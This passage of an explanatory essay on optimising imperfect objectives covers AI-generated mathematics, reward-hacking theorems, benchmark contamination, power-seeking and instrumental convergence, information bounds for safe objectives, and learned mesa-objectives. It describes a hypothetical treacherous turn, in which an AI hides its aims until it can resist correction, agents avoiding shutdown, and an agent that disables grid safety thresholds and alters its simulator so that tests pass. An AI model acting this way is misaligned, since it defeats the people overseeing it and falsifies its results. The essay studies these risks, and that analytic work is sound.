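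OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the same model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers* (2026) reports that in October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. Many, but not all, of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, so the exact check covers only part of the collection.

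### A correct proof can still be a proxy

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration against the race to solve famous problems. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

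The signatories don't dispute that AI can solve major problems. They argue that the number of solved problems used to be a fair measure of how much people understood, because solving a famous problem normally took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught, ideally until an undergraduate could learn them. A system that produces the solution directly can raise the number without the ideas reaching anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal Goodhart, like making an answer longer by padding it.

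Tao and the other signatories fear a reversal as well as a plateau, because mass-produced results "could destroy fertile ground". Supervisors give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. And ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them and pass them on. If good problems are limited, a solution that teaches nobody anything uses up a problem people could have learned a great deal from.

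Nobody has measured mathematical understanding before and after these results, so the reversal is a prediction. The link between proof and explanation does show signs of weakening. Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a way that others can follow. The volume is also hard to absorb. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a month to digest each manuscript, all 722 would take one person 60 years.

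Answers without understanding may also be less useful than they look. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong questions. June Huh, one of the signatories, said in an interview with 丁 and 舒 (2026), in *数学界的游戏规则被彻底改变了*, that mathematics is an unusually clear case because people can usually prove that an answer is correct. He argued that if correctness isn't enough even there, people should be more cautious in fields where quality is harder to verify.

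OpenAI says the results advance human knowledge and help others make progress. It has promised to improve the exposition and citations in later releases, and to pay for workshops on understanding major results from AI. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that mathematicians founded in September, rejects the idea that the October release advances the subject, and calls publishing over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

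Some mathematicians doubt that there is a single true objective. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but describes a spectrum from people who solve problems in order to understand to people who want understanding mainly as a way to solve problems. For the latter, a solved problem is much closer to the true objective. Gowers accepts that people also learn from the attempt. When he was about 11, he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that he later found useful.

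Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, 2026). The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested, so he thinks machine-checked results give them more to build on.

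The other reply, by M. Levent Doğan, points out that universities and journals rewarded producing papers long before AI. He finds it strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for producing output efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, similarly thinks that the signatories are right about AI companies but that the mathematical community hasn't pursued understanding either. On this view, mathematicians had been optimising a proxy for decades, but only as strongly as human effort allowed, and AI has made the optimisation stronger.

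Both sides could be right about the proofs and still disagree about the outcome. A correct proof that nobody understands yet can still be studied, which suggests that understanding is delayed. The signatories' predicted harm would occur if people stopped studying such proofs or stopped training to do so.

### Proxies that nobody can hack

Since even a correct proof can be a proxy, one might ask which proxies are safe to optimise in every circumstance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let J_U(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_V(π) the total true reward. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

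J_U(π′) > J_U(π) and J_V(π′) < J_V(π)

A proxy is unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a system can produce a full proof, a useful partial result or nothing, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The proxy gives 1 for a full proof and 0 for anything else. If the system must always produce the same kind of output, it has three possible policies. The proxy scores a partial result the same as nothing, but it is still unhackable because no switch between these policies raises the proxy while lowering the true value.

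Now let the system mix its outputs, for example by trying a risky approach that sometimes works.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always a partial result | 0 | 0.5 |
| A full proof 10% of the time, otherwise nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always a full proof | 1 | 1 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true value. The rewards are the same as before, but the larger set of policies makes the proxy hackable.

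Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if a policy that scores higher on it never scores lower on the true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same total.

The geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, in which policies are points and rewards are directions, shows why. Let u and v be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the proxy and the true reward, with an angle θ between them. If the policy moves in the direction u − v, the proxy changes in proportion to

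u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ

and the true reward in proportion to

v · (u − v) = cos θ − 1

Unless the angle θ between the two rewards is zero, there is a direction of change in the policy that raises one reward and lowers the other. A policy that takes every action at least occasionally can move a little in any direction, including this one. Hacking is therefore ruled out only if the angle is zero or one of the rewards is trivial and so has no direction.

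Restricting the set of policies helps only if the remaining policies can't be varied slightly in every direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically. The set of all deterministic policies is finite when there are finitely many states and actions. Allowing only near-optimal policies isn't enough, because they can still be varied slightly in every direction.

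The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that an optimiser will make it or that it will lower the true value by much. In the example, the policy with the highest proxy score always gives a full proof, and it also has the highest true value. Bad switches near that policy do little harm. Going from 97% full proofs and 3% partial results to 98% full proofs and 2% nothing raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true value by only 0.005.

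Greater capability can even remove the harm. If the risky approach succeeds 10% of the time, maximising the proxy lowers the true value from 0.5, the value of steady partial results, to 0.1. Once the risky approach succeeds more than half the time, it yields more true value than the partial results do. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, almost every proxy was hackable in the strict sense, but only about a fifth of cases showed a reversal.

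### Thousands of attempts at the same test

Machine learning researchers have often spent a decade optimising scores on the same public test sets, keeping the models that score best and building on them. Many feared that the field was selecting models that happened to suit those test questions.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers had merely been fitting the test images of two heavily used benchmarks. They collected new test images for each, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and accuracy gains on the old images generally came with gains at least as large on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting the old images, the latest models should have lost the most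 accuracy. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their score on one part of the test data while the organisers hold back another part for the final ranking. Entrants could submit repeatedly and keep the submission that scored best, but there was little sign of substantial overfitting.

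Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a model is truly 90% accurate, its score on 10,000 random images varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 1 point too high. A test score averages results on many separate images, so its errors follow something close to a bell curve, which is the mild case in the theory. Mania and colleagues (2019) add in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together, and picking the highest scorer favours lucky models less.

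Benchmarks are less reliable for language models, because their training data may contain the questions and answers, which lets a model score well from memory. The earlier calculation leaves out this possibility. *MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as they take place. It found strong signs that models had already seen questions from a popular 2024 contest, but the best models also did well on new competitions. Much of the measured progress was therefore real, although the old scores overstated it.

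The evidence is less reassuring for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that developers long used to compare coding models. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% on the benchmark and 53% on software projects outside it, which suggests that the models were relying on memory. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions and that some tests rejected correct solutions.

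Selective reporting can inflate a score without any leak. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, and objects that a company can do this and publish only the best result. If 27 equally good variants had ratings with a standard error of 10 points, the best would appear about 20 points better than it was. The company would be overstating its model, but the selection wouldn't have made the model worse.

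### Conditions for harmless strength

If every available option's proxy score is within ε of its true value, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best option. This is because the chosen option's score can be at most ε too high, and the best option's score at most ε too low. More search cannot reduce the true value of the result by more than 2ε. For legal games of Go, scored as players intend, ε is zero.

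This is a condition on the worst error, so a high average accuracy, like that of Gans's proxy, doesn't satisfy it.

Large errors can also be harmless, as long as they never make a bad option score higher than the good ones. If a proof checker rejects many correct proofs but accepts no incorrect ones, searching for proofs it accepts wastes effort but finds only correct proofs. Errors that are independent of the true value and have light tails are also tolerable, as the earlier theorems showed.

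In each case, the true value has to include everything the designer cares about that the search can affect. Checking a proof in Lean meets this condition if the designer wants to know whether a theorem is true, but may not if the designer wants students to learn why it is true. The guarantee also covers only the options that were available when someone checked the errors, so if a chess program later gains access to the computer's files, someone has to check the errors again.

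## Would a strong enough optimiser of an imperfect objective cause catastrophe?

The failures described so far led to a bad summary, a useless compiler or a misleading benchmark score. Most imperfect objectives have nothing to do with harming people, so a catastrophe needs a further explanation. One is that an AI with almost any goal could pursue it better after taking control away from people. Another, which researchers set out mathematically in 2026, is that acceptable outcomes are so rare among all possible outcomes that a very capable optimiser will miss them unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

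### Steps that help with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, most of which are forms of power. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off. An AI that maximises paperclips has reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because there would then be fewer paperclips. Money, energy, computing power and information are useful for nearly any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea mainly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it in 2008 and 2012.

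The argument doesn't require the AI to be hostile towards people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who imagined an AI that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People in his example are like the attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies left out, because both use resources that the AI could use to raise its score.

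A weak system gains nothing by trying to seize resources. If it tries to take over a data centre and fails, its developers will probably shut it down, and it will achieve less of its goal. Seizing resources becomes the best plan only when the system is likely to succeed.

### Behaving well until strong

An AI that understands its situation could also behave well on purpose until nobody can stop it. Arbital calls this a treacherous turn. Unlike in a simple context disaster, the programmers and the AI disagree about how the AI's plan will turn out in the long run. If V is the true objective, 0 is the value of never running the AI, and π is the AI's plan, including what it will do later, then

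the programmers' estimate of E[V | π] > 0

the AI's estimate of E[V | π] < 0

Suppose an AI maximises the total number of smiles, and honest work produces 100 a day. Giving people heroin would produce 1,000 a day, but the programmers would notice after ten days and edit the AI's goal. In two years the AI will be too strong for anyone to edit, and it could then produce a million smiles a day. The AI therefore does honest work until then, because this yields 73,000 smiles before the million a day begins, while giving people heroin now would yield only 10,000 before the edit.

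For those two years it behaves exactly as a well-designed AI would. A developer who measured the true objective at increasing levels of capability, as earlier sections suggested, would see steady improvement and no sign that it would later reverse.

For this to happen, the AI must pursue results far in the future, expect to become much stronger, and predict its programmers' reactions accurately. An AI that is still learning to predict those reactions may give itself away. In Arbital's version of the story, the AI first produces smiles by tickling people, and the programmers respond by changing its goal. A gradual increase in capability could therefore produce some clumsy early attempts. These would help only if developers treated them as warnings, and Arbital suggests that developers might just find them cute.

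### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues stated part of the older argument mathematically. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and follows the best possible policy. They ask what the agent does under most of the ways a given set of rewards could be assigned to the states, rather than under a single reward function.

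For example, an agent might be able to either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two places where it could stay for ever. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent aims only to maximise its long-run average reward. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and entering the room is the best choice in the other four. If the room had 99 places to stay, entering it would be best in 99% of the possible orders.

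The general theorem compares the options that two actions lead to. If the first action's options include a relabelled copy of the second's, then under certain technical conditions the first is optimal for at least as many reassignments of the rewards. An agent that is switched off usually stays in one state, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others open, so staying alive is best for most reward functions, even those that look nothing like the game's score.

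Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent has only one reward to collect. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

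More power isn't always optimal, even in this model. In one example, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. It keeps an extra option open by taking a detour, which is worthwhile only if the agent wants that option.

Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Trained systems rarely find optimal policies, and real agents seldom observe the whole state of the world. The results about "most" reward functions also count every reassignment of rewards equally, although developers try to choose good ones. The claim that agents would go beyond avoiding shutdown and accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

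### From useful power to a takeover

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this literature often moves too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the second, much stronger claim. Thorstad would find more money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

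This is a good objection to predictions about agents with many goals. It is a weaker objection to predictions about a maximiser whose proxy leaves out other people, because that agent has nothing to weigh against the money. Whether an AI would show restraint depends on what its objective contains, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

Thorstad also raises a problem for the theorem itself. Suppose developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With 100 states in Dreamland and two places to stay in the room, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98% of the reassignments. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents should walk into Dreamland and stay there, so developers would have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states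 as much the same, counting states doesn't predict its behaviour, and the same doubt applies to the many states that made staying switched on look attractive.

Tarsney defends a more limited version of the argument. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome, with goals drawn at random. More options never make such an agent worse off. But many pairs of situations can't be clearly ranked by how much power they give the agent. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other nine at random. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, and the rest are equally likely.

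| Agent's goals | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers a better chance of its one good outcome. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can't predict which situation it will choose.

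These difficulties disappear at the extreme. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well off as in any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful individuals face rivals. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends on how much stronger the optimiser is than everyone around it. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

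### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent seeks power. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing uninformed policies with uninformed reward functions. An uninformed policy contains no information about the world or about what the designer wants, like an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network would fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The best expected value of any uninformed policy is the *contemporary value*. An uninformed reward function also contains no information about what the designer wants, but the agent that maximises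 it understands the world perfectly. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network applied to its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. The best expected value from maximising an uninformed reward function is the *primordial value*. They expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value, and they set the threshold for catastrophe between the two.

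A toy problem illustrates the theorem. It has an endless list of outcomes, each of which is safe (worth 1) with probability 1% and otherwise unsafe (worth 0). Each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, and the designer has to fix the proxy without knowing which outcomes are attainable. Suppose 90% of policies lead to something safe, because most things an incompetent agent might do have little effect. The contemporary value is then 0.9. The primordial value is 0.01, because the attainable outcome that scores highest on an unrelated reward function is no more likely to be safe than any other. Let the threshold be 0.5.

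To see how much information the proxy needs, we can sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then choose one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable. Every outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

The agent picks the outcome in the chosen group that the proxy scores highest. The designer fixed the proxy before the draw, so the top-scoring outcome in every group was already determined. The agent's expected value is the share of these million outcomes that are safe, so it reaches the threshold only if about half of them are safe.

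Without information about the designer's preferences, each favourite has a 1% chance of being safe. The information needed to raise a probability from q to p is at least

D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, this is 2.33 bits. The groups have no outcomes in common, and knowing that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other, so the designer must supply this information separately for each group, for a total of at least 2.33 million bits. Concentrating on some groups doesn't lower this total. Making half the favourites certain to be safe and ignoring the rest, for example, would take about 3.3 million bits.

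The general theorem has the same form:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the threshold, V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward function. The attainability, a, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could produce any particular outcome, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes follow the same distribution and are independent of one another and of what is attainable.

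### Which probabilities make this impractical

A requirement of 2.33 million bits is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs take up. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so a developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. That would be expensive but possible. The claim that safe objectives are impractical therefore depends on much smaller probabilities.

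Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that operates a company's software. An outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to specify. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan that lists perhaps millions or billions of safe records, which would take up millions or billions of terabytes.

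A plan of that length corresponds to an attainability of one in millions or billions. The terabytes have to come from the other factor, D, which grows only logarithmically as good outcomes become rarer. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Its first column gives V̄ + σ̄/2, the level reached by maximising an unrelated reward.

| Unrelated-reward level | Attainability | Minimum information |
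|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power −1,000 | One in a billion | 62 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power −16 trillion | One in a million | A million terabytes |

The last row is what the example requires. Written as a decimal, its unrelated-reward level has nearly five trillion zeros after the point.

Good outcomes are probably not so rare. Writing out a record in full can take many more bits than picking out a safe one. If one record in 2 to the power 1,000 is safe, about 1,000 bits are enough to identify a safe record in a shared random list, however many terabytes each record fills. Safety would require terabytes of information only if terabytes of detail in the record mattered to people, and most entries could be different without anyone caring.

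A better defence would be that attainability is far lower than one in a billion, because no agent, however capable, can make years of logs match a particular record exactly. With an attainability of one in a billion billion and an unrelated-reward level of 0.01, the bound is about 290,000 terabytes. But this defence relies even more heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one record doesn't help to predict the value of another.

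### Similar outcomes have similar values

People don't evaluate every possible future separately. Someone who dislikes one blackout will also dislike one that happens a minute later. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem for outcomes that fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching any outcome in a group.

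They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If all the records in a group are attainable in the same circumstances, the group is no more attainable than any one of them.

This seems plausible for very small groups but not for broad ones. An agent might have an excellent chance of producing some year in which the power stays on, even if it has almost no chance of producing one exact year of logs. If any group has an attainability of one half, the first row's requirement falls from 2.33 million bits to fewer than five.

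One objection is that broad groups of outcomes contain bad ones as well as good ones. In Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid example, the proxy measures outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A year without outages achieved this way counts as a disaster because it makes a severe blackout much more likely. The designer can rule out this trick after noticing it, but other tricks may remain.

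The strength of the result therefore depends on how finely a designer has to divide up the future before everything in a group is about equally good. Nobody has measured this. The theorem gives a clear reason to worry if the designer needs billions of unrelated groups, but it doesn't show that human values have this structure.

### Measuring a catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) no longer use an unrelated goal as the benchmark for catastrophe, as they did in an early version of the March paper. They came to think that a definition shouldn't depend on what an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would achieve, because that is hard to establish.

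Their new definition has two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they get from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with their preferences, generated by the shortest possible computer program. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

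A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline, so η is close to zero. An η of 1 means losing the whole difference between the two values.

In a small grid world, people have already moved the state close to one they like, and they keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the state people had reached when the agent became available and 3.7 from their later improvements. The orthogonal value is zero, so at η = 0.5 any performance of 3.9 or below is catastrophic.

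For example, suppose a player of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks, has spent years building a city in a world of a billion blocks. A very short program could fill the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air, and either would wipe out the city. A program that short couldn't describe a pleasant park, or the city the player would hate most, perhaps one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of what people have built, which is bad but much better than what a malicious agent would do.

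*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy "catastrophic", without qualification, only if it drives the true value to its lowest possible level. Marklund and colleagues consider that too extreme, because the usual worry is about an AI that pursues the wrong goal, not one that tries to do harm. Marklund and colleagues' own definition can be used to say how bad a result is, but predicting the result still requires a model of the agent.

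### Limited capability and other ways out

Even a poor proxy can be useful to a limited agent. In the March paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and optimises the proxy under a KL penalty, as in Gans's model, but here a larger λ means stronger optimisation. The theorem assumes some chance that one of the best uninformed policies is truly better than another. Then for any limit on information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some value of λ lead to a better expected result than the contemporary value.

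The guaranteed improvement can be very small. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. A hint that is right 51% of the time contains about 0.0003 bits of information and can raise the expected value from 0.50 to at most 0.51. The theorem guarantees that a helpful proxy exists, but it doesn't show how to find one, whether an existing proxy qualifies or how large λ can safely be.

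The impossibility result also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world, which is why the toy problem has a million groups. If the designer could wait to see which group was attainable, a few bits about that group would be enough. Human feedback on a working system has some of this advantage, because people mostly judge things that have happened. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning its designer's preferences, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. Continued learning clearly couldn't prevent one if the agent behaved well only until it could resist correction, as in a treacherous turn.

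Another assumption is that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on the agent's actions, which makes the objective *consequentialist*. But developers also train systems to imitate human actions, and they can penalise an action, such as deleting a safety check, whatever its result. Marklund and colleagues reply that the great promise of superintelligence is doing things people don't know how to do. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing the cure, but can't demonstrate the actions that lead to it. This explains why developers will want to reward outcomes, but they could restrict actions as well, and the theorem doesn't cover that combination.

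Tarsney considers an agent with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. He says that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so power-seeking could still be more common on average. But developers know something about the systems they train, and they can try to create the aversion.

### Do small errors in values matter?

Thorstad points out that an AI that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but this alone is no reason to expect a disaster. Cross and colleagues seem to prove the opposite. In their model, the possible states of the world form a continuous, bounded space, and both the true value and the proxy vary continuously between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance in only a tiny share of states. They prove that, however small the tolerance and the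 share, some proxy meets this guarantee but reaches its maximum only where the true value is zero.

The proof constructs a proxy that equals the true value almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state. A simpler version involves two trains and two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People rate the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight and at 0 if they crash, with the other two settings in between. A proxy that matches these ratings but gives the crash 1.0 is right about three of the four settings, yet a maximiser will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a proxy could make the same mistake about one of them and still be right about 99.9999%.

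These results concern different kinds of small error. If a proxy is only slightly wrong about every option, as when it slightly overvalues green tea, optimising it can do only slight harm, however strong the optimiser is. Cross and colleagues' proxies are almost always right but completely wrong in one place, which is where a strong optimiser ends up.

The green tea example is harmless only if the total error stays small. Suppose everything else people care about is worth between 0 and 1 point in total, and the proxy adds a millionth of a point for every cup. At a thousand cups the error is 0.001. Beyond a million cups, tea counts for more than everything else combined, and an AI that can arrange for enough cups would give up the rest to get them. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping and agrees that it would be dangerous, but sees no good argument that developers will build systems with such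 values.

A proxy that includes everything people care about can still cause trouble if its weights are wrong. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, a restaurant's AI has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some weightings, the plan that scores highest on this objective is to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction completely. The damage has a limit, because the AI never passes up a plan that would improve one attribute without reducing the other.

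Cross and colleagues acknowledge proving only that disastrous proxies exist, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be good. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each kind of proxy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which might make an isolated spike unlikely, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

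Thorstad thinks modern systems are much less likely to make gross errors than older examples suggest. In one example, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

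This is reasonable evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the system in Russell's story, but it is weak evidence about what they would do under strong optimisation, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would give the same answer. Kouremetis's agents sometimes cheated even under the strictest instructions, so understanding a rule doesn't guarantee following it. Finding out whether a learned objective's errors are the harmless kind would require checking how it scores plans that only a much more capable system could devise, and people may not be able to judge those plans reliably.

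## Does the argument apply to systems that are not maximisers?

The theorems about catastrophe describe an agent that picks whichever option scores highest on its proxy. Developers rarely write such an agent directly. They train a network against the proxy, and its behaviour in a new situation depends on what it learned. It may not have learned to seek a high score.

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a language model gradually develops a habit of writing long ones. Best-of-n selects among answers the model has already written, so a long answer will often win even if the model was never trained on any score. A model might also write long answers because it infers that they score well. The model itself aims at the score only in this last case. If it found that short answers now scored higher, it would shorten its answers at once,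 while a model with only a trained habit would keep writing long ones until more training changed the habit.

### The objective a system learns

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because its designer, rather than the cap itself, searched for a way to keep water in the bottle.

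Training is also a search. It selects settings of a network's parameters by how well they do on a criterion called the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimiser, it has a learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective, but the learned objective is whichever one happened to do well in training.

In one example, an agent learns to get through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that tries to reach doors earns the same reward as one that tries to reach red things. The reward doesn't distinguish between them, even if training lasts ten times as long, though the extra training might make either agent faster. In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, the agent that seeks red things goes to the vase, and the extra training may get it there sooner.

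This moves the dangerous error from the reward to the agent's own objective. The reward for reaching doors might have a flaw that only a very strong optimiser would find, but an agent that seeks red things isn't looking for it. The agent's objective is further from what the designer wanted than the reward was, and nobody wrote it down. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People mostly don't care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

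Training doesn't always produce an optimiser. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect noughts and crosses. Internal search becomes worthwhile when situations vary too much for training to prepare a response to each, and Hubinger and colleagues sketch this with a simple formula. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. There are N kinds of situation, each needing a different policy. Producing a system that can do x bits of its own searching uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets a total of

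(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search costs 50. With 10 kinds of situation, training that produces no internal search gives each of them 100 bits, while spending everything on search gives only 20. With 1,000 kinds of situation, the figures are 1 bit without search and 20 bits with it.

If the formula is roughly right, a general-purpose agent is more likely to search internally than a narrow one. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model and warn that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimiser, partly because nobody has a precise general definition of one. An agent that does search might still be searching for red things.

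### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorem, has argued since 2022 that it is a mistake to assume that a system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. In the methods he had in mind, reward only determines how the algorithm changes the network, by strengthening the computations that led to a rewarded action. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves patterns of thought into the system, and those patterns don't automatically include thinking about reward, let alone valuing it.

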